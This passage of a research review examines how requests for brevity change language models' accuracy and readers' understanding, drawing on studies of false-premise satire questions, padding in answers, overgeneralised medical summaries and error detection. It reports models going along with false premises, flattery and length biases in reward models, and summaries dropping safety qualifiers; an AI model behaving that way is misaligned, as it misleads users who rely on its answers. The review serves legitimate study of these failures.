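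Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss these effects. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful correction, one that shifts the bias elsewhere and one that goes too far can all produce identical results on such a test, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training leads a chatbot to write new kinds of answer, which the corrected model may score wrongly. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published papers on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule this out.

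They recommend testing a correction by using it to train chatbots or to choose among their answers, starting from at least two different models. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. These measures could still miss a chatbot that shortens its answer by leaving out the fridge limit, because the answer would be short and correct. A developer would also need a list of the points each answer should contain to catch that omission.

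## What short answers do to accuracy and to readers' understanding

Researchers have measured accuracy and understanding as well as preference. Two results on accuracy seem to conflict. Models told to be brief repeated more falsehoods in one experiment but solved more problems in another.

### Questions with a false premise

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 language models for Giskard, which sells AI testing tools. To see how readily the models would repeat something untrue, the researchers turned stories from satirical websites such as The Onion into serious questions in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. In the paper's example of a bad answer, the model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the two countries'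 leaders.

Each model answered about 876 questions. For 446 of them, the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's question) included a request for a short answer, such as "in a few words" or "briefly". The other 430 had a neutral system prompt or none. Three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether the model had presented the satire as fact.

Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did significantly worse when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20%. The other six, among them GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max, showed no significant change. But with about 440 answers in each group, the test could easily miss a drop smaller than about seven points.

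This weakness seems separate from a tendency to agree with the user. Le Jeune and colleagues also varied how confidently a user stated a false claim, which made no significant difference to the three Claude models, although all three did worse when told to be brief. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the reverse pattern.

Dora (2025) argues in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own report on the results, that a good rebuttal needs space to point out the false premise, explain the error and give the correct information. A model that must be brief can therefore either go along with the false premise or seem unhelpful.

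That is plausible, but the models could pass without a full rebuttal. The judges were told to accept an answer saying that the model knew of no such event, and "I know of no such plan" is only six words. The request for brevity may instead have changed what kind of answer seemed appropriate. A question that starts with "Which country" and asks for only a few words invites the name of a country.

The published result covers only questions built from satire, so it does not show that brevity makes models less accurate on ordinary questions. The models are also old, and none was a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering. In a later round, described in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), reasoning models were better at refuting false claims that users stated outright, but no better at challenging those built into a question. Berenstein does not report whether asking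 for brevity still did any harm.

### Problems that large models got wrong

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that brevity can improve accuracy. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems from standard tests of mathematics, science, common sense and reading comprehension. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems. Hakim suspected that the large models were getting simple problems wrong because they wrote too much, and retested four large models and three small ones on those 115 problems with different instructions.

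| Instruction | Large models correct | Small models correct | Median length, large models (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 40.2% | 84.4% | 197 |
| Be brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 78 |
| Give only the answer | 61.7% | 69.5% | 57 |

Asking for brevity raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. Both groups did worse when they had to give only the answer, so including some reasoning helped.

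The accuracy gain from asking for brevity is probably smaller than it looks. Hakim picked these questions because large models had done badly on them, and almost any change of wording might have corrected some of the answers. The experiment did not include a reworded prompt that left out the request for brevity, which would have shown how many. Hakim also calls the result an upper bound, because the four large models were particularly prone to the problem.

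Some of the gain may have come from clearer formatting. For the multiple-choice problems, which made up 68 of the 115, the standard prompt consisted of the question and the word "Answer", while the brief version also told the model to reply with a letter. The scoring software counted an answer as wrong if it could not find a letter.

The reading problems fit this explanation. Their standard prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the brief prompt allowed ten words and asked for a reason. The small models' lead barely changed, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. The brief prompt did not ask for a shorter answer than the standard one, which weakens Hakim's suggestion that reading comprehension requires elaboration.

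The mathematics problems are better evidence for Hakim's theory, because the brief prompt asked for shorter working without specifying a new format for the answer. Small models led by 13.1 points without the brief prompt, and large models led by 7.7 points with it. But there were only 13 problems.

Even at face value, the effect on a whole test would be modest. The 115 problems are 7.7% of the total. If brevity added 26.3 points on those and changed nothing elsewhere, overall accuracy would rise by

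0.077 × 26.3 ≈ 2 points.

### Why brevity could help with one task and harm another

The two results may differ because the tasks do. When a question has a false premise, a good answer includes something the question did not ask for, and a request for brevity discourages that. A mathematics problem has one answer, and every unnecessary step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that each step has a 98% chance of being right and that any mistake spoils the result. A solution with five steps would then be correct 90% of the time, and one with 20 steps only 67%:

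0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

An extra step can also catch an earlier mistake, so longer working is not always worse. Neither Hakim nor Le Jeune and colleagues tested this explanation. Testing it would require giving the same models both kinds of question, with and without a request for brevity.

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they can reason at length and still give a short answer. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) found in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* that reasoning made up between 53% and 74% of the output of two small DeepSeek reasoning models on two sets of questions. In the older models that Giskard tested, the reasoning and the answer were the same text, so an instruction to shorten one shortened both. With a reasoning model, a developer could in principle shorten only what the user reads.

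### More facts, more mistakes

A longer answer usually contains more facts, any of which could be wrong. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models for five facts about each of 600 Wikipedia topics, both one at a time and all in a single question. Almost every model was more accurate when it gave one fact at a time. In the long answers, the models got the first fact right 51% of the time and the fifth 30%, although the later facts may also have been harder.

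Stopping after one fact would avoid many of these mistakes, but the reader would also learn less. At these rates, an answer with only the first fact is right about half the time, while an answer with all five has about two right and three wrong on average. The longer answer is less reliable but contains about four times as much correct information. The models were weak by today's standards, and a more accurate model would make fewer mistakes with each added fact.

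Islam and colleagues also report that success and failure run in streaks. After four correct facts in a row, the models got the next one right 57% of the time, and after three wrong ones only 24%. They call this momentum, but streaks can arise even if one answer has no effect on the next. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. Suppose that a model knows 60% of the facts about popular topics and 20% of those about obscure ones. After four correct facts, the topic is almost certainly popular, and the chance of a fifth is

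(0.6⁵ + 0.2⁵) / (0.6⁴ + 0.2⁴) ≈ 60%.

After three wrong facts, the topic is probably obscure, and the chance that the next one is right is

(0.4³ × 0.6 + 0.8³ × 0.2) / (0.4³ + 0.8³) ≈ 24%.

Both figures are close to the published ones. The streaks are therefore weak evidence that early mistakes in a long answer cause later ones.

### What a request for brevity removes

Poddar and colleagues wanted to save energy by making answers shorter, so they examined what long answers contain. Two of them labelled each part of 500 responses from ten models to simple, mostly factual questions.

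| Type of content | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| Core answer | 42% |
| Irrelevant text | 18% |
| Pleasantries and offers of further help | 5% |
| Repetition | about 2% |
| Additional helpful information | 21% |
| Explanations and reasoning | 11.5% |

Padding, which includes irrelevant text, pleasantries and repetition, makes up about a quarter of the total text. The instruction "Answer briefly" shortened responses by about 38% on average, and "Only provide the minimal answer" shortened them by about 60%. As a rough guide, a cut of more than a quarter has to remove some explanations or helpful information, even if all the padding is removed first. A cut of 60% would leave little more than the core answer.

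Whether that matters depends on what counts as the core. For the question about reheating rice, someone labelling the text could easily class the fridge limit as additional helpful information. Poddar and colleagues also found that one model sometimes dropped explanations and extra information when they asked it to cut only the conversational parts.

Poddar and colleagues report that the shorter answers were as good as the originals or better. However, they measured quality with ROUGE-L, which scores how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The reference answers were short, averaging between 4 and 68 tokens across the five sets of questions. Removing anything that was not in the reference answer, whether a pleasantry or a useful warning, therefore tended to raise the score. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that ROUGE cannot replace human evaluation.

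The score can miss omissions and wrong instructions, as in one of their examples, where they asked a model how to play music from an iPhone on an LG television. When told to give a minimal answer, the model included a reminder to check that the television supports AirPlay, Apple's system for sending sound and video to other devices. When told to answer briefly, it left out that check and began with turning on Miracast, a rival system that iPhones do not support.

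### Lost qualifiers in summaries of research

Qualifiers are easy to lose because a sentence usually reads well without them. "The drug helped most patients in this trial" can become "The drug helps patients", which is shorter but claims much more. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things instead of a specific group, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended a course of action.

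The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the models' summaries of them, contained a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee asked the models for either a plain summary or one that avoided inaccuracies.

| Writer | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original researchers | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
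| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models generalise more. Peters and Chin-Yee show that these conclusions were broader than those in the original text, not that all of them were false. A judge that counts hedging as filler could still prefer the broader versions.

Shortening a text does not have to make its conclusions more general. Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries of 100 full medical articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The odds that an AI summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high as for an expert's (95% range 3.06 to 7.70). Some of the changes, such as replacing "was" with "is", save almost no space. Peters and Chin-Yee did not ask for summaries of different lengths, so their results cannot show how much of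 the overgeneralisation comes from brevity.

### Omissions in medical texts

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most were positive. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* examined AI answers to patients' questions about diabetic kidney disease and found safety risks caused by omissions. The researchers recommend that answers include, where relevant, monitoring, advice for days when the patient is ill, and symptoms that need professional attention. They doubt that a general disclaimer would make up for leaving these out.

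*Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* offers the closest parallel to the claim that non-experts accept concise but incomplete answers. Patient representatives compared simplified versions of older patients' medical reports, written by either professionals or an AI model. They preferred the AI versions, which were concise and free of jargon, on every measure. Both of the study's expert raters considered the professionals' versions more complete, although one still preferred the AI versions overall. With only two experts, this evidence is suggestive at best. The texts also differed in vocabulary, so the patient representatives may have been choosing plain language rather than brevity.

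Readers sometimes judge AI summaries to be less concise but more complete than human ones. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records. They agreed that there was no superfluous information in 91.9% of ratings of clinicians' summaries, but in only 40.5% of ratings of AI summaries. They also rated the AI summaries as less likely to omit something important, and were more willing to use them without edits. These expert raters apparently tolerated a fair amount of padding in summaries they considered more complete.

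A very short summary can also be relatively complete. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, physicians compared one-line summaries by AI with one-line summaries by other physicians, without knowing which was which. The AI summaries scored higher for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. When summaries are limited to one line, their quality depends on including the most important facts.

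### Whether readers notice a wrong answer

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of an explanation affects how well people spot mistakes. They gave 24 professionals 15 questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser critical thinking test, which many employers use. One question asked whether a statement about free speech relied on a particular assumption. Each question came with a step-by-step analysis by ChatGPT and a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants had to say whether the response was correct. In seven of the 15 responses, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning before it unchanged.

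The table shows their estimates of how often participants judged the response correctly, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Length of explanation | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 72% (53% to 85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% (72% to 88%) |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% (54% to 93%) |

With short explanations, participants accepted about 75% of the wrong responses and 72% of the right ones, so they could not tell the two apart. They did better with medium explanations, accepting 46% of the wrong responses and 81% of the right ones. With long explanations, they accepted 69% of the wrong responses and 80% of the right ones.

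This seems to favor medium length, but the ranges are wide. A rough calculation from them gives z = 2.3 for the difference between medium and short explanations of wrong answers, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. The difference between medium and long explanations has z = 1.8, so it could be due to chance.

The more serious problem is that each question had only one explanation, and Friedman and colleagues sorted the 15 explanations into thirds by length afterwards. The seven wrong responses therefore average only two or three per length group. If the medium group happened to contain the most obvious errors, participants would have done better on it whatever the length. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between questions, but with so few questions it could not reliably separate difficulty from length.

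The explanations were all fairly brief, at 42 to 150 words, and participants could catch every planted error by checking whether the conclusion followed from the reasoning. The results may therefore not apply to omissions.

Longer explanations may also make people more confident in AI answers without making them better at judging those answers. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found this effect on confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

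### Whether ratings reflect understanding

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, collected ratings and tested comprehension in the same experiment. They recruited 150 people without medical training through Mechanical Turk to read plain-language summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts. A person wrote one summary of each abstract, and GPT-4 wrote six, following different instructions such as to be simple or informative. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions about the purpose, methods and results of the research, and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on qualities such as simplicity and coherence.

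Readers rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as the human-written ones but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading a human-written one, a difference that ratings alone would have missed. The human-written summaries were also the shortest on average. Standard readability formulas, which rely on word and sentence length, wrongly scored GPT-4's summaries as easier to understand.

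People and GPT-4 may have chosen different facts or explained them differently, so the experiment does not show that the human summaries worked better because they were shorter. The result also depends on the questions, which a language model wrote. Any that happened to cover details in the human summaries would have favoured those summaries. When participants wrote down what they remembered without seeing the summary, their recall did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

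Individual ratings did predict comprehension to some extent. Guo and colleagues analysed 459 responses from participants who had passed an attention check and taken a typical amount of time. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.7 to 4.8 percentage points more correct answers, depending on which quality was rated. With three questions each, that is about one extra correct answer for every seven to nine readers. Ratings of the summary's faithfulness to the original abstract predicted comprehension best, and ratings of simplicity predicted it least well, though the differences were small.

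Readers were also poor judges of their own expertise. Participants called themselves experts on the topic in 134 of the 1,346 responses in the full data, and they got all three questions wrong in about half of those. Guo and colleagues suggest overconfidence, but these participants also tended to spend less time on the task, so some may have been careless. A study that relies on crowd workers to report their own expertise could easily put the least attentive ones in the expert group.

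Arena voters also seem to overlook some kinds of inaccuracy. Berenstein found that models with higher Arena ratings tended to be more factual, but that the ratings were almost unrelated to how well models resisted misinformation. Berenstein suggests this may be because voters prefer models that do not contradict them. The evidence is not entirely clear, because Berenstein writes earlier in the same report that more capable models do resist misinformation better.

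Preference ratings are therefore only weakly related to understanding. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, ratings partly predicted which readers had understood a summary, but not which writer's summaries people understood better. Developers use ratings mainly for the second kind of comparison, to choose between models or styles of answer.
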